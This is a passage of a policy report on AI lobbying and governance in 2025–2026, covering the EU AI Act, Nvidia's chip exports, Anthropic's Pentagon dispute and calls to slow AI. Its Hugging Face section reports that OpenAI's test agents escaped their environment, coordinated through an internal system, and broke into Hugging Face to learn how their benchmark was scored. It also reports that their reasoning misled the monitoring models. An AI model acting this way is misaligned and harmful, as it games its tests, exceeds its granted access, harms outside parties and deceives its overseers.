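Google complained in January 2025 that other participants heavily outweighed developers. This was true of the number of organisations but not of their time with the drafters. Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain, a think tank, suggested the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, since the Act did not oblige the Commission to include nonprofit groups.

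The second draft separated "systemic" risks, which developers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce, from risks they need only consider. Google and Microsoft asked the experts, in identical words, to move "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to the optional list, and the experts did so in the third draft. The Center for Democracy & Technology objected in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that the Act itself gives bias and harm to privacy as examples of systemic risks. Members of the European Parliament called the narrowing of the law "dangerous" and "undemocratic" in a letter to the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, according to ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025).

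The third draft also softened the copyright provisions, replacing a ban on copyright-infringing uses of a model with a duty to make "reasonable efforts" to reduce the risk of infringing output.

Developers had leverage because the Commission would have been embarrassed if few of them signed the code. Paul Nemitz, a former Commission official, and Amin Oueslati, of the nonprofit The Future Society, argued in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (2025) that officials had made signatures the measure of success. They also said officials had shown the latest text only to a few leading American companies. They pointed out that the Commission could adopt the code without the companies' signatures and make it the official way to assess compliance.

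The Commission published the code on 10 July 2025. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it. The Commission announced 26 early signatories, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* currently lists 21 full signatories.

Meta refused to sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said the code created legal uncertainties and included measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Kroet, 2025). Meta had warned early in the year that it would not sign without significant changes, and the concessions in the third draft evidently weren't enough. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. It called other parts of the Act and the code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions an "over-reach", according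 to Legal60's *Elon Musk’s xAI to sign European Union’s safety and security code*.

### The request for a two-year pause

A week before the code came out, the leaders of more than 40 European companies asked the Commission for a two-year "clock-stop" on the Act. *Europe's top CEOs call for Commission to slow down on AI Act* (Kroet, 2025) lists ASML, Philips and Mistral among them. They wanted to postpone the duties on general-purpose models, due in August 2025, and those on high-risk systems, due in August 2026. Their best argument was that guidelines and standards were late, and companies could not prepare to meet unfinished requirements. They did not attack the law's purpose.

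The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied the next day that there was "no stop the clock", no grace period and no pause, according to IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline*. On 9 July, 52 organisations, academics and other experts supported that position in EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025), arguing that industry representatives were mainly responsible for the late standards. That is a good reply to the large companies that help write standards but a poor one to a small company that has no part in the process. The signatories also complained that the Commission had not yet set up the Advisory Forum, the Act's formal channel for involving nonprofit groups.

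In November 2025 the Commission changed course and proposed a "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to several digital laws that included a delay to the high-risk duties. The AI amendments became law as Regulation 2026/1744 and took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of those duties would have begun. The table compares the final terms with requests in the chief executives' letter and in lobbying papers cited in *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back of digital rights* (2026), by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl. DigitalEurope is a trade association whose members include the largest American technology companies.

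| Subject | What companies requested | Final terms |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring, education and border control | Two-year pause (chief executives); at least 12 months after standards appear (DigitalEurope) | Duties start on 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months |
| High-risk AI in products such as lifts and toys | The same | Duties start on 2 August 2028 |
| General-purpose models | Two-year pause (chief executives); pause the whole Act (Meta) | No pause |
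| Sensitive personal data for detecting bias | Allow it for all systems and general-purpose models (Google) | Broader permission for certain processing |

The fixed dates are less generous than DigitalEurope's formula, which would have delayed the duties for as long as the standards were delayed. Lawmakers also shortened the Commission's proposed delay to the rules on watermarking AI-generated content, which would apply from 2 December 2026 instead of February 2027, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*. New bans on AI systems that generate sexual abuse material involving children or intimate images of people without their consent would apply from the same day, according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*.

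Nonprofit groups had opposed any delay, but the rules on high-risk systems were delayed. The groups did better on general-purpose models, since the Commission's AI Office was still due to take on its full enforcement role on 2 August 2026, according to HaystackID's *Council Clears the AI Act Rewrite as the Enforcement Clock Keeps Ticking*. That role covers Meta whether or not it signed the code.

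### Budgets and meetings

Corporate Europe Observatory counted the meetings about AI that officials and members of Parliament disclosed in 2023, up to the autumn.

| Who held the meetings | All meetings about AI | With companies and trade associations | With civil society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior Commission officials | 97 | 84 | 12 |
| Members of Parliament | 277 | 185 | About one in ten |

Google alone had ten meetings with commissioners and their staff, nearly as many as all nonprofit groups combined. The group later put the corporate share of senior Commission officials' AI meetings in 2023 at 78%, lower than the 87% in the table.

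The digital industry's spending on EU lobbying rose from €97 million a year in 2021 to €113 million in 2023 and €151 million in 2025. Meta spent the most, at €10 million (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims*). These totals come from the EU's Transparency Register and cover all digital laws, though MLex's *Tech lobby's expenditure in EU hit record high* (2025) reports that AI was the most lobbied topic in the first half of 2025. *Tech giants top lobbying spending*, by Pisonero Hernández, gives a newer figure of €73 million for large technology companies, which cannot be compared with these totals because it covers only organisations that spend more than €1 million a year.

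None of these studies gives a comparable total for nonprofit groups. The companies' figures are uncertain too, because the law does not require lobbyists to register and there are no effective sanctions, as the Green member of Parliament Daniel Freund (2026) points out.

### Lobbying or industrial policy

The companies had far more access and got much of what they wanted, but governments may have wanted it anyway. A president who invites start-ups to dinner presumably already wants them to succeed. In April 2023, before most of Aleph Alpha's meetings with German ministers, an internal memo at Germany's economy ministry recommended making the ministry "visible" in AI. The minister, Robert Habeck, later said that Europe's future competitiveness depended crucially on developing AI there.

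Industrial policy also helps explain why Mistral and Aleph Alpha could achieve in months what Google and Microsoft had struggled to do for years. The small companies had little money for lobbying, but they were the kind of national champions France and Germany wanted to build. But the companies also seem to have influenced how the governments pursued that aim. Germany could have sought a national AI industry without adopting the approach Aleph Alpha had specifically asked for, which was to exempt models and regulate only applications.

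This explanation fits the code of practice less well. Moving discrimination to an optional list did little for European industry in particular, and two American companies had asked for it. Pressure from the US government may have contributed, since its mission to the EU had written to the Commission to object to the code, according to Euronews (2025).

Several factors supported the delay proposed in the omnibus. Standards were late, the Trump administration was threatening tariffs over digital rules, and manufacturers across Europe wanted more time. A group of European technology chief executives met the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, in late April 2026, and the institutions reached a provisional deal on 7 May. But The Next Web's *Europe’s biggest tech CEOs have formed a standing lobby group* notes that Germany had also been pushing for changes. The Commission had proposed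 the delay five months before the executives met von der Leyen, so their meeting can at most have sped up the deal.

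## Nvidia's chip exports and Anthropic's military contract

In the United States, the president's appointees decide which chips may be exported and what the military buys, so a chief executive can achieve a lot by persuading the president. Companies that lobbied over the EU's AI Act, by contrast, had to win over several institutions. Jensen Huang of Nvidia persuaded President Trump to reopen chip sales to China. Dario Amodei of Anthropic refused to drop two limits on military use of Claude, and the Pentagon stopped buying from Anthropic and told its contractors not to use Claude on Pentagon work.

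### Huang's three negotiations

Nvidia has more than 90% of the market for the chips that power AI systems, according to *How Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang won over Trump* (Mukherjee, 2025). In April 2025 the Trump administration restricted sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to sell in China under earlier export controls. Nvidia expected the restriction to cost it $5.5 billion in one quarter, according to TRT Global's *Nvidia reia vânzarea cipurilor H20 către China*.

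Two former employees said Huang used to consider government affairs trivial, according to *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang wins US chip sales reversal, boosts AI dominance*, a New York Times article carried by The Telegraph India. He later met Trump at Mar-a-Lago, testified before Congress and found an ally in White House adviser David Sacks. In July he told Trump in the Oval Office that American chips should be the global standard and that the US was giving up a huge market to Chinese rivals. Within days, Nvidia announced that the H20 could go back on sale.

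Mukherjee notes that officials linked the reversal to a trade deal over Chinese rare-earth magnets, while insiders credited Huang. Both explanations could be right, since Trump may have relaxed a restriction because of the trade talks and chosen this one because of Huang.

In a second negotiation, Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed in August 2025 to give the U.S. government 15% of their revenue from the chips they could now sell to China.

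The third concerned the H200, a much stronger chip about 18 months behind Nvidia's best. Huang discussed export controls with Trump on 3 December 2025, according to The Japan News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Visits Republicans* (2025). Less than a week later, Trump announced that he had agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to allow H200 sales in return for 25% of the proceeds. Huang later told two House committees that Trump had first asked for 50%, that he had suggested 15% himself, and that he had accepted when Trump decided on 25%, according to Cameron's *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says* (2026).

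In January 2026 the Commerce Department changed its rules to match. It began considering each licence application for such chips separately, where before it had presumed it would deny them. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. Nvidia could send China at most half as many of the chips as it sold for use in the US, and the sales could not reduce supply to American customers. An independent laboratory in the US had to test the chips first, and they incurred a 25% tariff when they entered the US on their way to China. Nvidia still could not sell China chips from its newest generation, Blackwell.

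### Beijing's part in the decision

Huang also needed China's government to let companies buy the chips. It had discouraged them from buying the H20, and Nvidia stopped making that chip in late August 2025, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia resumes production of AI chips for sale in China* (2026). By mid-May 2026 the US had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, but Nvidia had not delivered any, as Khaleej Times' *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026) reports. Trump picked Huang up in Alaska that week on his way to a summit in Beijing. Two months later Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (2026).

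Sales then picked up, and Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips in the quarter that ended on 25 October. For comparison, its data-centre business brought in $89 billion in the previous quarter. But on 17 November Colette Kress, then interim chief executive, told analysts that Nvidia was no longer shipping these chips to China. Financial Express found no public explanation from Nvidia for the halt.

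Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China. The Commerce Department had approved a similar number, nearly 580,000, according to files a House committee released. But if the $2.4 billion in Nvidia's accounts had paid for all the chips in Hong Kong, they would have cost $4,000 each, far below the normal price of such a chip. Either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of them as sales, or the Hong Kong figure is too high.

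The day before Kress's statement, the Commerce Department had tightened a different part of the rules. Chinese companies had been renting time on advanced chips in other countries' data centres. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere will give a Chinese-headquartered company more than a set amount of computing power. The rule also requires licences for certain advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries. According to *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), the department was trying to look tough after reports that it had ignored smuggling.

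At the end of 2026, Huang had permission to export chips, but Nvidia had stopped using it, and the overseas alternative for the company's customers was harder to supply.

### Whether selling chips keeps China dependent

Huang argues that export limits give Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, a protected home market in which to improve its products before selling them abroad. In IBTimes UK's *'We Cannot Make the Same Mistake'*, he compares this with 5G mobile networks, where he thinks the US gave up its lead. If other countries build on American chips, he says, American companies gain customers and Washington gains influence over technical standards. The dependence on American chips that he wants to preserve did exist in China before the US tightened its controls, when Nvidia had about 95% of the country's market for advanced chips.

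Amodei thinks the US should not sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). David Feith, who used to work on technology at the National Security Council and is now at the Hudson Institute, a think tank, gave evidence for this view in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs* (2026). He cited an estimate by the Institute for Progress, another think tank, that the chips Huawei produces in 2026 would have the combined computing power of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300s, about 1% to 2% of the US total of 6.89 million. Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's, and Feith expects the gap to widen.

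Huang said in December 2025 that restrictions had not slowed China's progress. But executives at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have said that access to chips is a major constraint, and they have no obvious reason to make American policy look effective. Feith also pointed out that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail without comparable American export controls to push it.

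Estimates of chip smuggling complicate both sides' arguments. Feith cited a study that estimated that the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million of Nvidia's older H100 chips had been smuggled through 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total computing power. Feith treats smuggling as a sign that the controls hurt, but it is also a sign that they can be evaded. If so many chips reach China anyway, American companies that obey the rules give up revenue for less security than the rules are meant to provide.

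The strongest evidence against Huang's argument is what has happened since July 2025. The US twice offered China chips that were better than Huawei could make in quantity, and Beijing discouraged its companies from buying them. Beijing therefore protects Huawei's home market whatever Washington decides. Huang could answer that Beijing learned from the earlier bans not to rely on American suppliers, and he may be right. But if so, it would be hard to restore that reliance by selling the H200, and he told reporters in 2025 that China would not accept degraded chips. The logical next step would be to sell Blackwells, which would give up much of the advantage that the controls protect.

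Huang's and Amodei's views on chip sales both suit their companies. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, skipped a meeting with Huang in 2025 because he did not consider Huang "an objective, credible source" on the subject. A senator could reasonably be just as skeptical of Amodei, since Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and gains if they have fewer chips.

### The president and Nvidia's board

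Huang resigned as chief executive and director on 12 November 2026, four days after apologising for being unfaithful to his wife. His affair was with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. US officials suspect her of ties to Chinese intelligence, which China denies. Megaspeed is under investigation for smuggling chips to China and denies wrongdoing. Nvidia's independent directors hired outside lawyers to investigate, according to Observer's *Jensen Huang Resigns. Colette Kress Takes Over Nvidia Days Before Earnings* (2026).

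The board at first rejected Huang's offer to return. Vice-President JD Vance then led a weekend of calls urging the directors to reconsider, and officials assured them that Huang was no security risk. According to a Reuters account in Mint's *Not just Donald Trump, JD Vance used his Silicon Valley connections*, Trump and Vance also argued that Huang was uniquely important to American open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify and which Huang has defended in an open letter. The board reinstated him on 23 November. "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do," Trump said, according to The Straits Times' *Trump tapped Vance as emissary to Nvidia board to ease concerns*.

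As at OpenAI in 2023, people without a vote on the board got a chief executive reinstated. But this time the pressure came from the government that decides where Nvidia may sell its products. The directors could still defend the decision as good for shareholders, since Nvidia's shares opened 33% higher that day.

In December, Huang faced hostile questions from both parties in Congress. He told the House committees "I do not recall" or "I don't know" 260 times, according to the committees' count (Los Angeles Times, *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall*, 2026). Huang says in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) that Nvidia has created a board committee on national security and export controls and appointed a chief compliance officer.

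### Two limits on Claude

The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government. Anthropic had a $200 million contract and was the first frontier developer to put models on classified military networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). In September 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* describes a court petition in which Anthropic says it gave up every restriction except its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and in weapons that kill without human control.

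On 27 February 2026, Trump and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced on social media that they would remove Anthropic from the government's supply chain. In early March, Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. The Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work. Contractors can still use Claude in work for other customers, and civilian agencies can still buy it.

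On the same day as the move against Anthropic, Sam Altman announced that OpenAI had agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. Altman said the agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. But OpenAI accepted use for all lawful purposes, with limits that relied heavily on existing law and Pentagon policy. The two companies' stated principles were close, but they differed over whether a supplier could hold the Pentagon to a limit that the law did not already impose.

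### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Whose conduct counts | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What counts as a risk | Sabotage or subversion | Sabotage, or to "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Retaliation for speech | Found | Rejected |
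| Result | Struck down on 27 August 2026 | Upheld 2–1 on 25 September 2026 |

The California court held that an American company enforcing its contract in good faith was not an adversary committing sabotage. It also found that the Pentagon had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech.

The appeals court was interpreting a broader law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, which counts as manipulating how the product works. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had "no reason to doubt" the company's noble intentions, but decided that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". They thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to stop it doing work the contract allowed.

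The rulings are compatible on what the two laws mean, and the majority said it had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions. The rulings are harder to reconcile on retaliation, because both designations came from the same dispute in the same week.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the panel or the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor. This objection has force, because every AI supplier trains its models to refuse some requests. Anthropic also complained that Hegseth had skipped the notice and the chance to respond that the law requires. The majority had called such lapses harmless because notice and a response would not have changed his mind. That is an odd test, since the procedure is meant to give officials reasons to reconsider. On 18 November the government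 urged the court to deny the rehearing, arguing that the case raised no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The designation remains in force unless the court rehears the case and changes the result.

### Why the results differed

The simplest explanation is money. Huang offered the government a share of his sales, whereas Amodei offered it a product with restrictions. A 25% cut of $2.4 billion in sales would be $600 million, a small sum for Washington but one that Trump could present as a win. Private interests may also have played a part. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records Senator Elizabeth Warren saying that Trump apparently owned tens of millions of dollars of Nvidia stock. Huang testified that he did not know of any such stake.

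Huang also had unusual access to the administration. He called Trump and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, his "two primary contacts" there, according to Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang's legal team received White House ‘guidance’ before Congressional testimony*. He said he spoke to each a handful of times a year. Huang told reporters that Trump would phone at 10:30 at night, according to Semafor's *Nvidia CEO ‘proud and delighted’ to support Trump ballroom* (2025). Nvidia gave $25 million towards the White House ballroom about a month before the H200 decision. Huang says the two were unrelated, according to WKNO's *Nvidia's Huang said 'I do not recall' 138 times* (2026). The timing alone can't prove a connection, and Huang told the committees that he did not routinely keep messages.

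Huang's access to Trump explains how he got his argument heard better than it explains why he won. Trump had once considered breaking up Nvidia but dropped the idea when aides told him how hard it would be for competitors to catch up. Nvidia dominates a market the president cares about, so it would have had a hearing even under a less sociable chief executive.

Party politics probably mattered more for Anthropic. Sacks had publicly attacked the company, and Anthropic made its first gift to Public First Action in the month the dispute became public. But the Pentagon had made its demand five months before that gift. The judges did not split neatly by party either. Trump nominated both judges in the majority, and George H. W. Bush, also a Republican, nominated the dissenter, Karen LeCraft Henderson.

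The difference between Huang's and Amodei's requests best explains why the talks with Anthropic failed. Huang asked the government for permission and accepted its conditions, while Amodei asked the government to accept a condition on itself. OpenAI's agreement suggests that the Pentagon would accept similar wording if it could judge for itself what was lawful. But this doesn't explain the designations, because the Pentagon could have ended a $200 million contract and bought from OpenAI without restricting what its contractors used. The California court's finding of retaliation explains that step more convincingly, though the appeals court disagreed. The breach was not total, since Amodei signed the White House accord on AI safety four days after losing his appeal. Huang also signed it.

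### Who should limit military use

The main objection to Amodei's position is that it is undemocratic, because voters can replace a president but not the head of a private company, least of all one whose founders control most shareholder votes. Commanders also need to know that a tool will work in an emergency. A supplier that trains limits into a model can affect a military operation long after the sale, which a truck maker can't easily do.

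Anthropic's best reply is that a supplier may decline a sale. It did not claim a right to stop the Pentagon from building autonomous weapons with someone else's model, and the Pentagon had accepted a usage policy when it started using Claude. *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026) reports the company's warning that the ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

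The reply is weaker once the military relies on the product. If Claude is already part of a classified system, refusing one use can disrupt others until the Pentagon installs a replacement. A contract could address this by listing forbidden uses in advance and requiring long notice before the supplier changes the model. Neither side's concern about reliability requires the government to punish a company that refuses a contract's terms before signing.

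The democratic objection also applies to Huang, though less visibly. In his written statement to the Senate, he says that "the U.S. government sets policy" and that Nvidia's job is to comply. Yet he spent much of 2025 getting that policy changed, and Warren says he also lobbied successfully to keep chip restrictions out of that year's defence bill. Congress, like the president, is part of the elected government. The AI Overwatch Act, one of the bills Feith supports, would write limits on the most capable chips into law and require the Commerce Department to notify Congress before approving sensitive sales. Huang could still appeal to Trump, but Trump could no longer waive those limits on his own.

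## Calls to slow AI development, from nonprofits in 2023 to chief executives in 2026

In September 2026, Amodei proposed limiting how fast every frontier developer, including his own company, improves its models. This was a much broader limit than the one at issue in his dispute with the Pentagon, which concerned what one customer could do with Claude. Nonprofit groups had been asking for a slowdown since March 2023, but for most of that time the heads of the leading developers either opposed this or acknowledged the danger without agreeing to slow down.

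### Three open letters

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter calling for all AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and for governments to impose a moratorium if they refused. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. No major developer paused. Altman said the next month that the letter lacked technical nuance and that OpenAI wasn't yet training GPT-5. Musk had registered xAI about two weeks before the letter came out, so he was calling for a pause while preparing to compete with OpenAI, which was ahead.

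The Center for AI Safety took the opposite approach that May, with a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed. Signing was easy because the sentence didn't commit them to anything. That November, 28 countries and the European Union acknowledged at a British summit that AI could cause catastrophic harm. The Center's statement may have helped make the subject respectable, but ChatGPT's success had already caught governments' attention.

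In October 2025 a third statement, organised by the Future of Life Institute, called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all cognitive tasks, until scientists broadly agreed that it could be developed safely and the public strongly supported developing it. The signatories included Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, the Trump ally Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, a national security adviser to President Obama, but no head of a frontier developer signed.

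Congress did not act on the 2025 statement, but in September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that he was responding to an Anthropic researcher's resignation that week.

### A lawsuit to freeze development

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They asked the court to stop the five companies from developing or deploying new AI models, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. The plaintiffs' press release, which the Orlando Advocate published as *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI*, describes a narrower freeze on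 the most advanced systems.

The groups rely on California's unfair competition law and argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance. Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general, used the same two areas of law when he sued OpenAI four days later. Unlike an attorney general, who sues for the public, a private group must show that it has lost money or property. The plaintiffs say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat from AI. The California Supreme Court accepted this kind of loss in 2023, in a doctors' association's case against the insurer Aetna, provided the group wasn't spending the money just to be able to sue.

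The remedy may be harder to win. Judges often order a company to stop a particular harmful practice, but these plaintiffs want to stop development across most of an industry, including models that have not yet harmed anyone. A judge would have to decide which new models count as more advanced and when the freeze should end. The order would not bind Chinese developers or any American company outside the five.

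States have already made narrower requests in other courts. In September Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and the motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Eight other states sued OpenAI in October over harm to ChatGPT users. They want an order against self-improving models unless the company can ensure those models share human values.

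Much of the nonprofits' complaint draws on statements by the defendants' own executives. Amodei has put the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at one in four, and Musk has said it could destroy civilisation. Matthew Platkin, the former New Jersey attorney general who filed the case, argues that companies may not legally release products they know are unsafe. "These companies must match their rhetoric with action," he said in Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech’s Advanced, Unregulated, and ‘Insane’ AI*.

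### What the executives proposed

In May 2023, Altman suggested to senators an agency that could grant and withdraw AI developers' licences. He also wanted independent experts to audit models. Later that month, he and two other OpenAI co-founders proposed an international authority for superintelligence, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. He returned to that idea at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026.

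In May 2025, however, Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous for America's lead. By then the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model that came close to OpenAI's, and the new administration was hostile to regulation. His testimony doesn't show whether he had changed his mind about what would work or had supported licences only while OpenAI was well ahead.

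Amodei, by contrast, came to support stricter regulation. In 2024 he wanted California to let companies write their own safety protocols, and in 2025 Anthropic supported laws that mainly required disclosure. In June 2026 his *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for an agency like the one that certifies aircraft. Outside experts would test every model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release, but only because of those dangers. He explained that nobody had known in 2023 and 2024 what form the risks would take, so early rules might have required pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers.

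Hassabis proposed an industry-funded international body to set standards. Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that Altman, Musk and Satya Nadella of Microsoft endorsed the idea. Jensen Huang of Nvidia defended open-weight models in an open letter. Mark Zuckerberg had promised a "personal superintelligence" for everyone in a short essay in July 2025. He acknowledged that it would raise new safety concerns and said Meta would have to be careful about what it made openly available, but he proposed no outside check.

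The table compares the consequences of these ideas, including releasing a model's weights (Huang's row) and leaving decisions to the developer (Zuckerberg's row).

| Proposal | Who tests | Who can block a release | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman: international authority | The authority's inspectors and auditors | The authority, by restricting deployment | Not specified |
| Amodei: aviation-style agency | The agency, or private evaluators it authorises | The government, for four kinds of risk | Developers, if they hire private evaluators |
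| Hassabis: standards body | Testers following the body's protocols | Gold mentions no such power | The industry |
| Huang: open weights | The developer, then anyone who downloads the model | The developer beforehand, nobody afterwards | Whoever does the testing |
| Zuckerberg: personal superintelligence | The developer | The developer | The developer |

Amodei's plan is the only recent one in the table with a clear power to stop a release, but its evaluators could become dependent on the companies that hire them. To address this, Anthropic's detailed proposal would bar evaluators from having financial ties to the developer and use a system of ratings and assignments to keep companies from choosing the most lenient evaluator, according to The Decoder.

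Huang's and Amodei's positions would be hard to reconcile. A regulator can order a company to switch off a model on the company's servers, but it can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. A power to reverse releases therefore works only for closed models such as Anthropic's, and a regulator would have to be stricter with open models before release. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who wants to run AI models, so it gains if more people can run them.

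### The break-in at Hugging Face

None of the proposals in the table involves slowing research inside a company. That idea became mainstream among executives only after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data.

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It had weakened their usual tendency to refuse such work, and most of the activity came from a research model that it used only internally. The test was a benchmark called ExploitGym. Avcioglu (2026), in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*, sets out what OpenAI later reported:

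1. The agents turned an internal system for distributing software into a message board, on which they shared technical information and coordinated.
2. They exploited flaws in OpenAI's own infrastructure to reach the internet.
3. They found Hugging Face credentials that someone had left exposed and combined them with weaknesses in the platform.
4. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of the machines that process Hugging Face's datasets, took full control of at least one server, and downloaded four private code repositories.

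The agents had concluded that Hugging Face might hold solutions to the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. METR, the nonprofit evaluator, later found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it before anyone at OpenAI had linked it to the company's tests. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and told Hugging Face the next day and the public on 21 July. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reports that OpenAI had earlier failed to act on several signs that models were exploiting security flaws and escaping their test environments.

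OpenAI let three researchers from the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research investigate at its offices. But it set the terms, limiting the investigation to the week of the attack, although the agents had been hacking through various systems for two months, and allowing only a few days on site. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* also reports that METR used AI models to help analyse the records, and that the agents' reasoning often misled these models. OpenAI's own report covered the full two months in less depth.

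Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to descriptions of the agents as "rogue". She argued in Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* that OpenAI had told the system to do a task and given it access, and that few people understand the limits of the isolated environments in which companies test models. On this view, companies need ordinary engineering discipline, and liability when they fail to apply it, rather than a plan for machines that escape human control. Her explanation doesn't make the incident reassuring, because a company with some of the world's best engineers failed to contain its own test, and better hacking models will make containment harder.

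### The employees' petition and a resignation

A week after OpenAI's disclosure, about 1,200 employees of frontier developers published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to control the pace of automated AI research. They wrote that each company and country was under too much competitive pressure to slow down alone.

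Amodei signed it, as did four other Anthropic co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and senior researchers at Meta and Google DeepMind. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode, helped organise it.

The petition did not call for an immediate slowdown, although some news coverage said it did. The blogger Mowshowitz argues in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that this restraint made it possible to gather so many signatures, because people could support having a way to slow development without agreeing on when to use it. Danny Sawyer of Google signed even though he thinks deliberate pacing is extremely difficult and could do more harm than good. He preferred a planned approach to a panicked one. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the petition, and Altman said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

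On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years, announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. He accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet.

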